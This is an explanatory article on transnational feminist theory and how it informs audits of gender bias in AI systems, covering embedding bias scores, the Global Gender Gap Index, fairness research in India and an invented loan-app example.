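# Transnational feminism and gender bias in AI systems

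## What transnational feminism and gender bias in AI mean

Transnational feminism is a school of feminist theory and an activist movement. Its members study how globalisation, colonial history and capital link gender inequalities in different places, without assuming that women everywhere share one experience. The theory took shape in North American women's studies departments in the 1990s, well before auditing machine learning models became a field, and for most of its history it had little to do with computers. Gender bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system depicts or treats people according to gender. Some researchers now use transnational feminism to decide what to test in AI systems, where to test it and whose judgement of the results should count.

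### Where the name came from

Nobody seems to know for certain who first used the phrase "transnational feminism". A textbook chapter called *Transnational Feminism* says that mainstream academic feminism in the United States began to recognise a transnational feminist project in 1994, with the anthology *Scattered Hegemonies*. Its editors, Inderpal Grewal and Caren Kaplan, both worked in postcolonial studies, the study of what colonial rule left behind. In a later interview, in *Transnational Feminist Pedagogy*, Grewal and Kaplan (2013) recalled being bothered in the 1980s that postcolonial scholars studied one nation-state at a time and had little to say about diasporas or people on the move. They traced this habit of studying single nation-states to Cold War "area studies". They also objected that women's studies treated feminism as an American project that spread outward, from "the West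 to the Rest".

Feminists who adopted the label "transnational" were rejecting two existing ones, "international" and "global". The philosopher Herr (2013) explains in *Transnational, Third World, and Global Feminisms* that "international feminism" presupposes a world of separate, sovereign nation-states. "Global feminism" called on women to look past the nation altogether. White Western feminists developed it in the 1980s, partly in answer to Black feminists who had accused them of ignoring race and empire. Robin Morgan, its best-known exponent, held that everyone born female shares "a common condition" despite variations in degree. Transnational feminists rejected its slogan of global sisterhood and kept borders in their analysis. The keyword entry *Transnational* describes an approach that stresses the political effects of borders while treating them as human constructions that people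 and money cross.

M. Jacqui Alexander and Chandra Talpade Mohanty gave the term its fullest early definition in their 1997 collection *Feminist Genealogies, Colonial Legacies, Democratic Futures*. Looking back on that book, Alexander and Mohanty, in *Cartographies of Knowledge and Power*, say they avoided "international" because in US women's studies the word had merged with the values of capitalism and with global sisterhood. Their definition has three parts:

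1. The scholar thinks about women in similar contexts in different parts of the world, rather than about all women across the world. Garment workers in Dhaka and Los Angeles would be such a pairing.
2. The object of study is a set of unequal relationships between peoples. It is not a set of traits that foreigners (in the American usage, everyone who is not a US citizen) supposedly have.
3. The analysis covers economic, political and ideological processes, and it requires antiracist and anticapitalist positions that make solidarity possible.

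Unlike the third part, the first two don't require a researcher to be an anticapitalist. A researcher could compare women in similar circumstances across countries and trace the unequal relations between those countries without holding that view, but Alexander and Mohanty would probably not call the result transnational feminism. Much of the work on AI that borrows from the theory adopts the comparisons more readily than the politics, although the founders did not separate them.

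Herr notes that since 2000 many writers have used "transnational feminism" and "global feminism" interchangeably, and that the later global feminists are much more alert to differences among women than Morgan was. Alexander and Mohanty concede that their version of the idea comes from their own situation as immigrant women of colour in North America. The activism is older than the academic name. Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era, a network concerned with the economic position of women in poorer countries, began in India in 1984. The founders of Women Living Under Muslim Laws came from countries including Algeria, Sudan and Pakistan and were worried about changes in family law.

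### Global North and global South

Older writers use the terms First World and Third World. Most writers now say global North for the richer, formerly colonising countries and global South for the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. These terms are shorthand and don't fit every country neatly. Australia and New Zealand belong to the North. Ireland also counts as North although it was a colony, and Thailand counts as South although it was never formally colonised. The World Economic Forum classes Oman as a high-income country, but few people would count it as part of the North.

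The bigger problem with dividing the world into global North and South is the variation within countries. Both regions contain rich and poor people, and people move between them. Herr uses "third world women" for women who come from the South, whether or not they still live there. A software engineer in Nairobi and a woman across the city who labels images for an AI company are both in the global South, but their dealings with AI may have very little in common. The division is useful for averages, such as how much training data comes from each region, but is a poor guide to any particular woman's situation.

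### How a model learns that nurses are women

Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara, was researching a novel when she asked a text generator for a story about a doctor and a nurse. The system made the doctor male and the nurse female, and it kept to stereotyped roles when she gave it more prompts. When she asked about the pattern, it attributed the pattern to training data and "word embedding". UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, describes the exchange in its June 2024 explainer *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality*. The system's explanation was roughly right, although a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence because it generates that account in much the same way as it generated the story.

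A language model starts as a very large set of numbers that contain no knowledge. During training, a program gives it a stretch of text without the next word (or piece of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word the writer used, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. If writers follow "the nurse said that" with "she" far more often than with "he", the model will come to assign "she" a higher probability, even though nobody enters a rule about nurses. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which can weaken a stereotype in one language or type of prompt but leave it in place in another.

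Models that handle pictures learn associations from captions. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one part that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training moves the two lists closer together when the picture and caption match and further apart when they don't. If most photographs with "engineer" in the caption show men, the list for "engineer" ends up close to the lists for pictures of men.

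An AI model learns from the writing and photographs that people have put where developers can collect them. Those people are not a representative sample of humanity. According to UN Women, only 20 percent of women in low-income countries are online. It links this digital divide (unequal access to devices, connections, skills and useful content) to gaps in the data, and so to bias. The link is plausible, though a low share of women online does not by itself show what a model has learned about them.

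### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The lists of numbers have a name. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text or an image inside a model, and training arranges these lists so that things which occur in similar settings get similar ones. To measure how close two embeddings are, researchers usually take the cosine similarity. They treat each list as an arrow from the origin and compute the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

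cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The fraction is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model represents "woman" as (3, 4), "man" as (4, 3) and "nurse" as (5, 12). The lengths are 5, 5 and 13. For "woman" and "nurse" the dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63, and dividing by 5 × 13 gives 0.97. For "man" and "nurse" it is 4 × 5 + 3 × 12 = 56, and dividing by 5 × 13 gives 0.86. The same model represents "engineer" as (15, 8), which has length 17.

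| Word | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.97 | 0.86 | +0.11 |
| engineer | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

The last column is a simple bias score. In this invented model, "nurse" leans towards women and "engineer" towards men. Doubling "nurse" to (10, 24) would not change its score, because the score depends only on the vector's direction.

Such scores appeal largely because they take little computation, but they are easy to over-interpret. A difference of 0.11 has no natural unit, so it can be interpreted only by comparison with other scores from the same model. The score also doesn't show whether the model exaggerates. In many countries most nurses are women, so a researcher needs a human baseline, a record of what people in a given place say or believe, before calling the association a distortion. The toy model also has a single arrow for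 "woman", which represents women in Oslo and Lagos alike, and a transnational feminist would object to that premise. A researcher can embed "a woman in Nigeria" instead, and some audits do something similar.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly distinguish between two kinds of harm that an association in a model can cause. Representational harm comes from stereotyped, demeaning or missing depictions of a group. Doğuç's doctor and nurse are an example, because a system that produces such stories for millions of people repeats a view of who does which work, even though no one lost a job over this story. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. A program that ranks women's applications lower than equally good ones from men causes this kind of harm, even if no user ever sees a stereotyped sentence.

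The same association can lie behind both kinds, since a company may build a hiring tool on a language model. It doesn't always, so evidence for one kind is not evidence for the other. Some cases have features of both. Natacha Sangwa, a Rwandan student whom UN Women quotes, says that women who use AI to diagnose illness often get inaccurate answers because the systems miss symptoms that present differently in women. This case is best described as allocative because care is a resource, although the cause she describes is a gap in how the data represent women's bodies.

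Allocative harm is also harder to observe than representational harm. Anyone with access to a model can prompt it a thousand times and count how many of the doctors in its outputs are male. To find allocative harm, an investigator has to know what decision a system influenced, for whom, and what would have happened otherwise, and the organisations that hold those records seldom publish them. Headline figures often don't distinguish the two kinds of harm. The explainer cites a count by the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership, which found gender bias in about 44 percent of 133 AI systems, and both gender and racial bias in 25 percent. The explainer doesn't break the count down by type of harm or by country, so the count is of limited use for a question about women in different places.

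### What the Global Gender Gap Index measures

To test whether a model's bias follows real gender inequality, researchers need a measure of that inequality in each country. A common choice is the Global Gender Gap Index, which the World Economic Forum has produced since 2006. It combines 14 indicators in four groups: economic participation, education, health and political power. The method appendix to the Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2022* describes the calculation.

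First, the Forum turns each indicator into a ratio of women to men. If women hold 20 percent of ministerial posts, the ratio is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Next it caps the ratio at parity, normally 1, so a country where women are ahead of men scores the same as one where they are level. The two health indicators have their own caps. For healthy life expectancy the cap is 1.06, on the assumption that women naturally live longer. Capping the ratios hides women's lead in many economies. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025*, women were more likely than men to enrol in higher education in 109 of the 148 economies it covered.

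The Forum then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each group. Indicators that vary less between countries get more weight, because otherwise the one that varies most would dominate. In 2022 primary school enrolment had a weight of 0.459 within education and university-level enrolment only 0.121, so a one-point gap in primary enrolment lowered a country's education score nearly four times as much as a one-point gap in university enrolment. The final score is the plain average of the four group scores, from 0 to 1, and the Forum also expresses it as the percentage of the gap that a country has closed.

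Some of the data are less precise than the decimal places suggest. The equal pay indicator comes from a survey of business executives' opinions. Where wage data were missing, the World Economic Forum assumed that women earned 75% of what men did. It probably made this assumption most often for countries with limited statistics.

The index is designed to measure gaps between women and men regardless of a country's overall level of resources. A country that sends 95 percent of girls and 95 percent of boys to secondary school gets a ratio of 1 on that indicator, and so does a country that sends 30 percent of each. This is why the rankings surprise people. Gibson (2026) reported in *20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing* that Iceland came first among 145 economies in the 2026 edition, with 93 percent of its gap closed, and Namibia came fourth with 84.5 percent, just ahead of the United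 Kingdom. The average Namibian woman is much poorer than the average British woman, but on these 14 indicators she is about as close to equality with the men in her country. Wealthier countries do tend to score higher, but only slightly. In 2025, the World Economic Forum gave high-income economies a collective score of 74.3 percent, low-income economies 66.4 percent, and lower-middle-income economies 66.0 percent.

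A high score therefore does not mean that women in a country live well. For this reason, a technical paper from the United Nations Development Programme proposes two indices, one for women's status relative to men and another for women's empowerment. The Forum's index is also a national average, so the same figure covers a minister in Windhoek and a farm worker in the north of Namibia. A study that finds a model's bias rises or falls with the index shows that bias is related to the average gap between women and men. It does not yet show how bias relates to poverty, colonial history or differences among women.

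Transnational feminists care most about those things. Researchers on AI bias can already study some of them without the theory. They can break results down by country, by language, or by race and gender together. The last approach follows from intersectionality, the view that gender, race, class and other systems of disadvantage combine and have to be understood together. These methods are fairly capable, so the question is whether transnational feminism reveals or explains gender bias that they miss.

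## What the theory says about globalisation, inequality and difference

Transnational feminists begin by criticising how researchers put women into groups. Chandra Talpade Mohanty made that criticism in *Under Western Eyes*, written in 1984, which examines books by Western feminists about women elsewhere. She doesn't discuss computers, but most of her argument concerns what a researcher can conclude from facts about a group. The same question arises whenever someone reports a result for "women in India" or "women in Africa".

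### How scholars produced an "average third world woman"

Mohanty worked mainly from nine books in a series on women in the Third World, published by Zed Press. She thought some of the series excellent, but she repeatedly found the same portrayal of a woman who is poor, uneducated, bound by tradition and a victim of male violence, colonialism or Islam, depending on the author. Mohanty calls this figure the "average third world woman", though the term does not refer to a statistical average.

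They reached this view partly by assuming that women are a group with common interests before looking at how women live. Perdita Huston studied women in six countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Mexico, and concluded that they had much the same needs, which better development policies could meet. Mohanty replies that an educated housewife in an Egyptian city and her poor, uneducated maid do not have the same interests. For example, a law that raised maids' wages would help the maid at the housewife's expense.

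Even women in a much smaller group may not share the same circumstances. Maria Rosa Cutrufelli's account of marriage among the Bemba of Zambia implied that Bemba women lost the protection of tribal law under colonial rule. Under that law, a man faced a heavy penalty for seducing a girl after her initiation ceremony but none for abducting a girl before it. Mohanty concludes that "Bemba women" had no single position in the old system, so it is hard to say what they lost as a group.

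She also objects to what she calls an arithmetic method. Some of these books list countries where women wear a veil and treat the length of the list as proof that men control women's sexuality throughout those countries. The count is sound as a description, but a veil doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. During the Iranian revolution of 1979, middle-class women put on veils to show solidarity with working-class women. A few years later, the law required all Iranian women to wear one. A count would record the protest and the compulsion as the same fact.

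Mohanty gives a similar warning about households headed by women. Their number was rising in the American middle class, where it might reflect independence, and also in Latin America, where most of the rise was among the poorest. Survey researchers check for this problem before they compare groups' scores by testing for measurement invariance, meaning that an indicator measures the same thing in every group.

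The authors also divided each society into men, who have power, and women, who don't. This division hides the power some women have over others, such as a housewife over her maid, and makes women's resistance hard to notice. It also needs a standard of comparison, and Mohanty thinks the authors implicitly used a Western woman who is educated, modern and in control of her own body. She argues that this picture of Western women and the picture of Third World women depend on each other, not that Western women are really like this.

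Part of the problem is attitude. Mohanty wonders whether anyone in 1984 would write a *Women of Europe: Roots of Oppression* to match Cutrufelli's *Women of Africa: Roots of Oppression*. But a scholar with no condescension would still get the wrong answer by counting veils. Mohanty says that her criticism applies to anyone who uses these methods, including Third World women. Hiring researchers from the South would therefore not solve the problem unless they also used different methods.

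Mohanty's example of good work is a study by Maria Mies, a Western feminist, of women in Narsapur, India, who made lace at home for the world market. Exporters and families regarded them as non-working housewives who made lace in their leisure time. Mies showed that this belief kept the industry going, because women who don't see themselves as workers rarely organise for better pay. She could explain their poverty without calling them passive or generalising about Indian women. Mohanty still wants researchers to generalise, but from cases like this one.

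Mohanty read nine books from one publisher, which is enough to show that a mistake exists but not how common it was, and she says her comments apply only to those texts. The essay's influence is easier to establish, since many recent developments in feminist work on globalisation respond to the failure she described, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Globalization*.

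### What Mohanty changed in 2002

Mohanty returned to the essay some sixteen years later, in *"Under Western Eyes" Revisited* (2002). Many readers had taken her to oppose all generalisation, or to think that Western and Third World feminists could never work together. She puts this down largely to the rise of postmodernism in American universities, where many scholars had come to distrust any large-scale explanation of society. She also admits that her own wording had left room for it. She quotes with approval the sociologist Sylvia Walby, who pointed out that Mohanty had called much white Western feminism wrong, and not merely different. A critic can only say that if both sides share some standards. (What those standards should be is a separate dispute.)

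The larger change was in what she criticised. Western scholarship still bothered her, but she thought other feminists had dealt with it well enough, and she now considered capitalism "a far more urgent locus of struggle". She says her framework had not changed, but the world economy had become more brutal.

Mohanty also began using the terms "One-Third World" and "Two-Thirds World" alongside North and South. She took them from Gustavo Esteva and Madhu Suri Prakash, who sort people by quality of life regardless of where they live. A wealthy family in Mumbai belongs to the One-Third World and a homeless woman in New York to the Two-Thirds World. Mohanty, by then a professor in the United States, put herself in the One-Third World. The terms account for rich people in poor countries, but she concedes that they leave out the history of colonial rule, so she kept the older terms as well.

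In the most contentious part of the second essay, Mohanty argues that an analysis of power should start from the lives of the most marginalised women and "read up the ladder of privilege". She claims that in a tightly connected capitalist economy, poor women in the South and indigenous women have the most inclusive view of how power works. Philosophers call this epistemic privilege. She does not claim that every disadvantaged group sees more clearly.

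Her main example comes from the Indian scientist and activist Vandana Shiva. Peasant and tribal women in India share knowledge about seeds and medicinal plants that no individual owns. The World Trade Organization's patent rules recognise only private owners, so a company can patent a product derived from the neem tree, while the women whose communities developed the knowledge have no recognised claim. Someone who started from the company's accounts would probably never notice the women's loss.

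This is a good argument for asking the women, but it doesn't quite establish epistemic privilege. The women knew about the plants and how they shared them. Shiva, who has a scientific education and an international platform, connected that knowledge to trade law. The example supports a weaker claim, that people at the bottom of a system have information that people at the top lack and an outside analyst needs. This is enough for most research purposes.

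Some of Mohanty's statistics also deserve caution. She writes that women own less than one-hundredth of the world's property, an often-repeated figure that no good survey evidence supports, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

### Scattered hegemonies

Mohanty's later work mainly opposes global capitalism. Inderpal Grewal and Caren Kaplan had earlier described many sources of domination, and they titled their 1994 anthology *Scattered Hegemonies*. A hegemony is dominance that lasts largely because people take it for granted. Their examples, quoted in Herr's *Reclaiming Third World Feminism* (2014), include the structure of the world economy, patriarchal nationalism, customs defended as "authentic", local systems of domination, and legal oppression at several levels.

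Grewal and Kaplan call these hegemonies scattered because they think power is no longer based in the old imperial capitals. A few hundred multinational corporations move money and production around the world, and some have more economic power than most states. Culture doesn't flow in only one direction, because people in former colonies rework what arrives from abroad to suit their own history. Grewal and Kaplan therefore reject the division of the world into a powerful centre and a weak periphery. They also reject the division into "global" and "local", because each contains elements of the other.

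For example, a garment worker sews shirts for a foreign brand. The brand sets the price of a shirt, and the factory owner sets her hours to meet it. Her government keeps unions out of the factory to attract investment. A politician praises her as a daughter of the nation, and her brother tells her that a decent woman comes home before dark. Each of them controls only part of her life. They don't coordinate, but each makes it easier for the others to get their way. Even if the brand doubled what it paid, she might still have to hand over the money at home.

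In this theory, the West, local men and local traditions all contribute to women's oppression, so neither the West nor men are solely to blame. Grewal and Kaplan want researchers to compare several overlapping oppressions instead of looking for one theory of women's subordination. They want activists to form alliances based on what they are resisting, whoever they are.

The idea's weakness is that it rules out very little. Almost any injustice fits somewhere on the list, and researchers can't use the list to determine which item matters most in a given case. The idea is more useful for deciding where to look for injustice than for explaining it.

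### Debt, care and factory work

The theory is more definite about economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have lent to heavily indebted countries since the early 1980s on condition that they adopt structural adjustment policies. These policies require countries to remove regulations, open their markets to competition and cut public spending on welfare.

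Feminist economists such as Diane Elson asked what happens to work when the state stops paying for it. Suppose a hospital sends patients home two days early to save money. Somebody still has to feed and wash them, and in most families a woman does it without pay. The hospital's accounts show a saving because they leave out her hours. If she has a paid job, she may have to give it up, or a daughter may miss school to help. In Mohanty's terms, structural adjustment moved responsibility for welfare from the state to the household, and to the women in it.

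Defenders of free trade reply that open markets raised employment and productivity in developing countries and lifted many people out of severe poverty. The philosopher Alison Jaggar judged globalisation "a system hostile or antagonistic to women". These views are partly compatible, because a family's income can rise while the mother's working day gets longer. The harm the policies did is also hard to measure, because governments that accepted these loans were usually in trouble already and might have cut hospital spending anyway.

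In a background paper for the United Nations, Razavi accepts that the state-led development policies of earlier decades had serious shortcomings, especially for women. She thinks governments should have corrected and extended those policies rather than reversing them.

Women's factory work in the Third World took off in the 1960s and was a major phenomenon in dozens of countries by the 1980s, according to Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous peoples. Companies in very competitive industries feared that the women they employed in their own countries would join unions and ask for better pay, so they looked for cheaper workers abroad. Many of their new factories were in export processing zones, where governments relax taxes and rules for exporters. Around 1980, women made up an estimated 75 to 85 percent of workers in these assembly plants. Most of these women were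 young, single and childless.

Employers and officials often explained this preference by saying that women have naturally nimble fingers and don't mind dull work. Elson and Ruth Pearson challenged this explanation in a 1981 article whose title includes the phrase "nimble fingers make cheap workers". They argued that girls learn to work quickly and accurately with their hands before they reach the factory, at home and above all by sewing. Because mothers teach the skill and no college certifies it, employers can treat it as natural and class the job as unskilled, which helps to hold wages down. Mies had found something similar in Narsapur, where people called the lacemakers' work leisure.

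Elson and Pearson thought that factory jobs could make women's lives better as well as worse. A wage can loosen a father's or husband's control over a woman, tighten it if he sends her out to work and takes the money, or replace it with a male supervisor's. Evidence is needed to show which of these happens, and some of it is hopeful. Naila Kabeer interviewed garment workers in Dhaka for *The Power to Choose* (2000), and many said that their earnings had given them more self-respect and more say at home. There is similar evidence from the lacemakers. They looked down on lower-caste women who worked outside the house, but they could see that those women earned more, and they told Mies that they would be willing to work together in some kind of factory.

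Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2006) found that girls' schooling tended to improve relative to boys' where clothing and shoe exports grew. In Guatemala, female enrolment rose by ten percentage points to almost 93 percent of male enrolment, and in Indonesia it rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent. In Brazil and China, female enrolment in secondary schools rose relative to male enrolment, then fell back as these exports shrank as a share of the economy. The economists suggest that growth in other industries may have given boys more reason to study. The figures fit the idea that factory jobs encourage families to educate girls, but they don't prove it, because much else was changing in these countries. More schooling also does not necessarily mean more independence.

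Razavi, Pearson and Danloy, who edited a collection of studies on the subject, warn that writers on development often assume that paid work improves a woman's standing at home and in public. Mohanty similarly worries that the teenage girl in a global factory has become a stock figure, much like the veiled victim in the books she read in 1984. Such girls exist, but they are also daughters, consumers and sometimes organisers, which writers overlook when they mention only the factory.

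Elson and Pearson's argument about skill applies outside manufacturing too. By the mid-1990s companies were using telecommunications links to send data processing to educated women in poorer countries, who cost much less to employ.

### What the theory says about the digital divide

The founding texts contain little about unequal access to technology. In 2002 Mohanty mentioned a "profoundly unequal 'informational highway'" in a list of problems that also included militarisation and the growth of American prisons, but she did not develop the point. At the time, only a small minority of the world's people were online.

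Her economic argument suggests how she might have continued. To use the internet, a woman needs money for a device and a data plan, schooling in a language widely used online, public investment in a network that reaches her village, and some free time. If structural adjustment reduced several of these at once, the digital divide is both a new inequality and a result of older ones. A charity that gave a woman a phone would remove only one obstacle. This is an inference from the theory, and only surveys of who is online can test it.

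Feminist networks had a more practical interest in the internet, which made it much cheaper to organise across borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some feminists see online communication as a new transnational space where people can build networks without a hierarchy. Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN), a network that has long worked on economics, came to the subject through that work. In recent years it has worked with the Indian organisation IT for Change on what the two call feminist digital justice. This covers the ownership of data and platforms as well as access to them, since access alone does not give women a say over the companies that collect their data.

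A network that works by email and video call will hear mostly from women who have access to both, speak good English and have office jobs. Enthusiasts for online organising tend to overlook this problem. Critics of transnational feminism made a similar complaint before the internet was widespread.

### Does the theory neglect the nation-state?

Herr makes that complaint most fully. She shares most of the theory's aims but thinks its best-known proponents overlook the nation-state, where women's movements do most of their work. She relies on the political scientist Amrita Basu, who found that local and national women's movements direct most of their demands at the state. They have been most successful when they engaged with it, sometimes as opponents and sometimes as partners, while keeping their own identity. The state matters to them because parliaments pass inheritance laws and ministries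 pay for clinics, and no transnational body can do either.

Herr supports her argument with the example of export factories, where a foreign company exploits workers under conditions their own government approved, often as part of a trade agreement. The workers therefore have to fight both the company and their government. She also mentions indigenous women who campaign for national self-determination alongside the men of their communities and put it ahead of equality within the group. Grewal and Kaplan tell feminists to respect women's own choices in their historical setting, but also write that the "need to free feminism from nationalism discourses is clear". Herr doesn't see how they can hold both positions in a case like this.

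She also worries about who speaks. Networks that are good at lobbying attract money from foreign foundations, and that money gives them the power to set the agenda at world conferences. Herr reports that some networks have focused more on physical violence and on civil and political rights, which Western feminists also prioritise, than on the economic rights that matter more to many local movements. Basu found that transnational activism had caused distrust in countries with strong local movements, and may have widened the gap between a well-connected elite and most other women.

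Herr's argument about nationalism is weaker than her argument about the state. She uses the two terms together throughout, but a feminist can dislike nationalism and still lobby the health ministry. Grewal and Kaplan's sentence is about nationalism, so it doesn't show that they would oppose such lobbying.

Defenders can also say that Herr is describing one branch of the theory. She herself notes that several transnational feminists have carefully studied nations and nationalism, and that Alexander and Mohanty wrote in 1997 that a focus on the state seemed crucial in the Third World. The two later discussed how states and corporations together favour heterosexual citizens, through measures such as welfare rules and the Defense of Marriage Act in the United States. But Herr's point about success still stands. If Basu is right, anyone who wants to change women's circumstances has to know which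 government is responsible for them, and they can't learn that from an analysis of global capitalism alone.

### A theory from North American universities

A related criticism is that transnational feminism is itself a product of American academia. The textbook chapter *Transnational Feminism*, from an Indian university course, says that the theory has flourished in the same American universities that earlier promoted a naive solidarity among all women, and that lecturers there often teach it as a way of studying foreigners.

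Alexander and Mohanty tested a similar charge by examining thirteen syllabi from women's, gender and sexuality studies courses in the United States, six introductory and seven more advanced. They found real progress since the 1980s, as writing by women of colour and Third World women was now central. However, most of the courses presented the transnational either as something that happens outside the United States or as an extra topic in a course still built around American and European history. One course gave it two weeks out of fourteen. None of the introductory courses asked students to think about the ethics of producing knowledge about other cultures.

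Alexander and Mohanty examined only thirteen syllabi, which they chose because each made some gesture towards transnational feminism. That choice probably makes the result more damaging, because if even these courses treated transnational feminism as an extra, other courses are unlikely to have done better.

Mohanty had already called this habit the "feminist-as-tourist" model in 2002. Students spend a week on dowry deaths in India or on women who make Nike shoes in Indonesia, then return to a course that treats American women as complex people with everyday lives. The course includes third world women but reduces them to an average type. Mohanty prefers courses on subjects such as sex work or prisons, in which students compare women's situations in several countries, including their own, and look for connections.

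The theorists' replies to the charge are fairly modest. Grewal and Kaplan say they designed their textbook for American classrooms and know some readers find it too American, but that teachers in other countries have used it. Alexander and Mohanty hope their questions can be specific to a place without being confined to it, and insist that activists produce knowledge that universities don't have. They also point to movements that began in response to events outside the United States, such as the Committee on Academic Freedom in Africa, which brought North American teachers and students together in 1991 to support Africans resisting World Bank plans for their universities.

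Where an idea comes from affects which problems get attention, though it doesn't make the idea false. The theory's origins in places like Ithaca and Berkeley help to explain why immigration and American foreign policy take up so much of this literature. They also leave transnational feminists open to their own criticism. Transnational feminists ask who has the authority to describe women in the South, and in their own field it has often been professors in the North, many of them migrants from the South.

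### What the theory commits one to

Transnational feminists disagree about nationalism, about postmodernism and about how much of women's inequality to blame on capitalism. Mohanty would put opposition to capitalism on any list of commitments. The following claims are more widely shared, and a researcher can accept them without settling those disputes:

1. Nobody should treat the women of a country or region as one group without checking. The gap between a housewife and her maid may be wider than the gap between two housewives in different countries.
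2. The same fact can have different causes and meanings in different places. A comparison needs local evidence of what the fact means, as well as a count.
3. Inequalities in different countries often have connected causes. A researcher should look for the loan, contract or trade rule that links them, and should not stop at listing differences.
4. Several powers act on a woman at the same time, among them companies, governments, religious authorities and relatives. A study that looks at one of them alone is likely to misjudge the harm and recommend the wrong remedy.
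5. Women at the bottom of a system know things about it that the people who run it don't. What they report is evidence, and researchers should collect it and check it as they would any other evidence.

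## From the theory to questions about AI systems

Anyone who measures gender bias in an AI system has to choose which groups to compare, what counts as unfair treatment and which language to test in. Critics of AI fairness research say that researchers have usually made these choices with the United States in mind and then applied the results everywhere. The critics call this a Western frame, although most of their examples are American.

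### Categories, laws and tests from the United States

OpenAI's developers checked CLIP for social bias with photographs of members of the US Congress and a collection of faces called FairFace. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) point out in *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* that FairFace's racial categories come from the US Census, with "Southeast Asian" and "Middle Eastern" added. One label, "Indian", is a nationality that covers people of many ethnic groups.

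Some researchers sort faces by skin tone instead, often on the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist developed to classify how skin responds to ultraviolet light. This doesn't help much in India, where skin tone corresponds only loosely to the groups that suffer discrimination, according to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021).

Many definitions of fairness come from American law. Early researchers studied policing, housing and loans in the United States, so they drew on the Civil Rights Acts and the Fair Housing Act. They also borrowed legal terms such as "disparate impact", which means harm that falls more heavily on one group even though the same rule applies to everyone. A researcher who works from the categories in those laws will check for race and sex but probably won't think of caste.

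A more practical problem is that tests designed for English can be hard to use elsewhere. A common test counts how often a model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" rather than "he". That test doesn't translate directly into Turkish, which has one pronoun for both. In Hindi, many verbs change with the gender of the subject, so a sentence can be biased without containing a gendered pronoun. Other tests swap one name for another and check whether the model's answer changes. Researchers in the United States can take names from census and social security records, but Sambasivan and colleagues say that no comparable collection of Indian names was available.

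### What went wrong in India

Sambasivan and colleagues, who worked at Google, made the main early case against applying this frame outside the West. Of the 138 papers that the leading conference on AI fairness published in 2019 and 2020, they found only one that dealt with a non-Western country in any depth. They also interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience of marginalised communities or social justice, and examined AI systems in use in India.

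Fairness tests normally assume that each record describes one person. Indian women often borrow phones, so a phone's history may mix a woman's calls with her husband's. In door-to-door surveys, the man who heads the household often answers for the women, and the interviewer records his answers as theirs. A dataset can therefore pass a check for equal numbers of men and women while containing mostly men's opinions.

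Several interviewees talked about lending apps, which judged the many Indians with little or no credit history by their text messages, calls and contacts. Popular apps favoured users who phoned their parents every day, stored more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. A middle-class man with his own phone is more likely to fit this profile than a woman who shares one. One interviewee had studied women who borrowed in the names of male relatives to avoid bias, and then repaid the loans. The lender would record those repayments as the men's, so a model trained on the records could learn to rate men as safer borrowers.

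Data used to stand in for wealth or social group also mean different things in different places. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in a village its owner is the richest person around. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses.

Most of these are errors of measurement, which a careful statistician could correct without changing the definition of fairness. But nearly all the interviewees also brought up reservations, the quotas that India's constitution provides for historically excluded groups. The quotas first covered Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, and Adivasis, the indigenous peoples, and later extended to women and others. Depending on the policy, they cover between 30 and 80 percent of places. A system that fills quotas treats people from different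 groups differently to repair past exclusion, and it would fail some standard fairness tests for doing so. Better data won't settle whether this treatment is fair, because the disagreement is about values.

The interviews can show how bias arises but not how often. Sambasivan and colleagues spoke to experts rather than borrowers, and 25 of the 36 were men. They also describe the West as a place where journalists, activists and fairly responsive companies restrain AI, which seems too favorable. Their main warning, which doesn't depend on this view of the West, is that adjusting models to suit India can be "window dressing" when the people who build the models are so remote from the people the models affect.

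### A loan app that passes its test

An invented example shows how a system can pass a fairness test and still leave women with far fewer loans. In a town of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a lender offers loans through an app that scores people from their phone records. Six hundred men and 300 women own phones, and all of them apply. The model approves half of each group, so 300 men and 150 women get loans.

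| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the town | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Own a phone and apply | 600 | 300 |
| Get a loan | 300 | 150 |
| Approval rate among applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all adults who get a loan | 30% | 15% |

Someone who wants parity between women and men would usually compare the approval rates, find no difference and pass the app. But the share of adults who get a loan is the share who apply multiplied by the approval rate:

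- Men: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Women: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The whole gap comes from phone ownership, which the test leaves out because it covers only people who apply. The lender could close the gap by giving 225 of its 450 loans to each sex, but it would then approve 37.5 percent of male applicants and 75 percent of female ones, and fail the original test. As long as twice as many men as women apply, no lender can approve both sexes at the same rate and also give them equal numbers of loans, unless it rejects everyone.

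The lender could reply that it didn't decide who owns a phone, and that some women may not want a loan. This defence is reasonable if women without phones can borrow at a bank branch. It is much weaker if the app replaced the branch, because then the lender chose a method that excluded 700 women before the model scored anyone.

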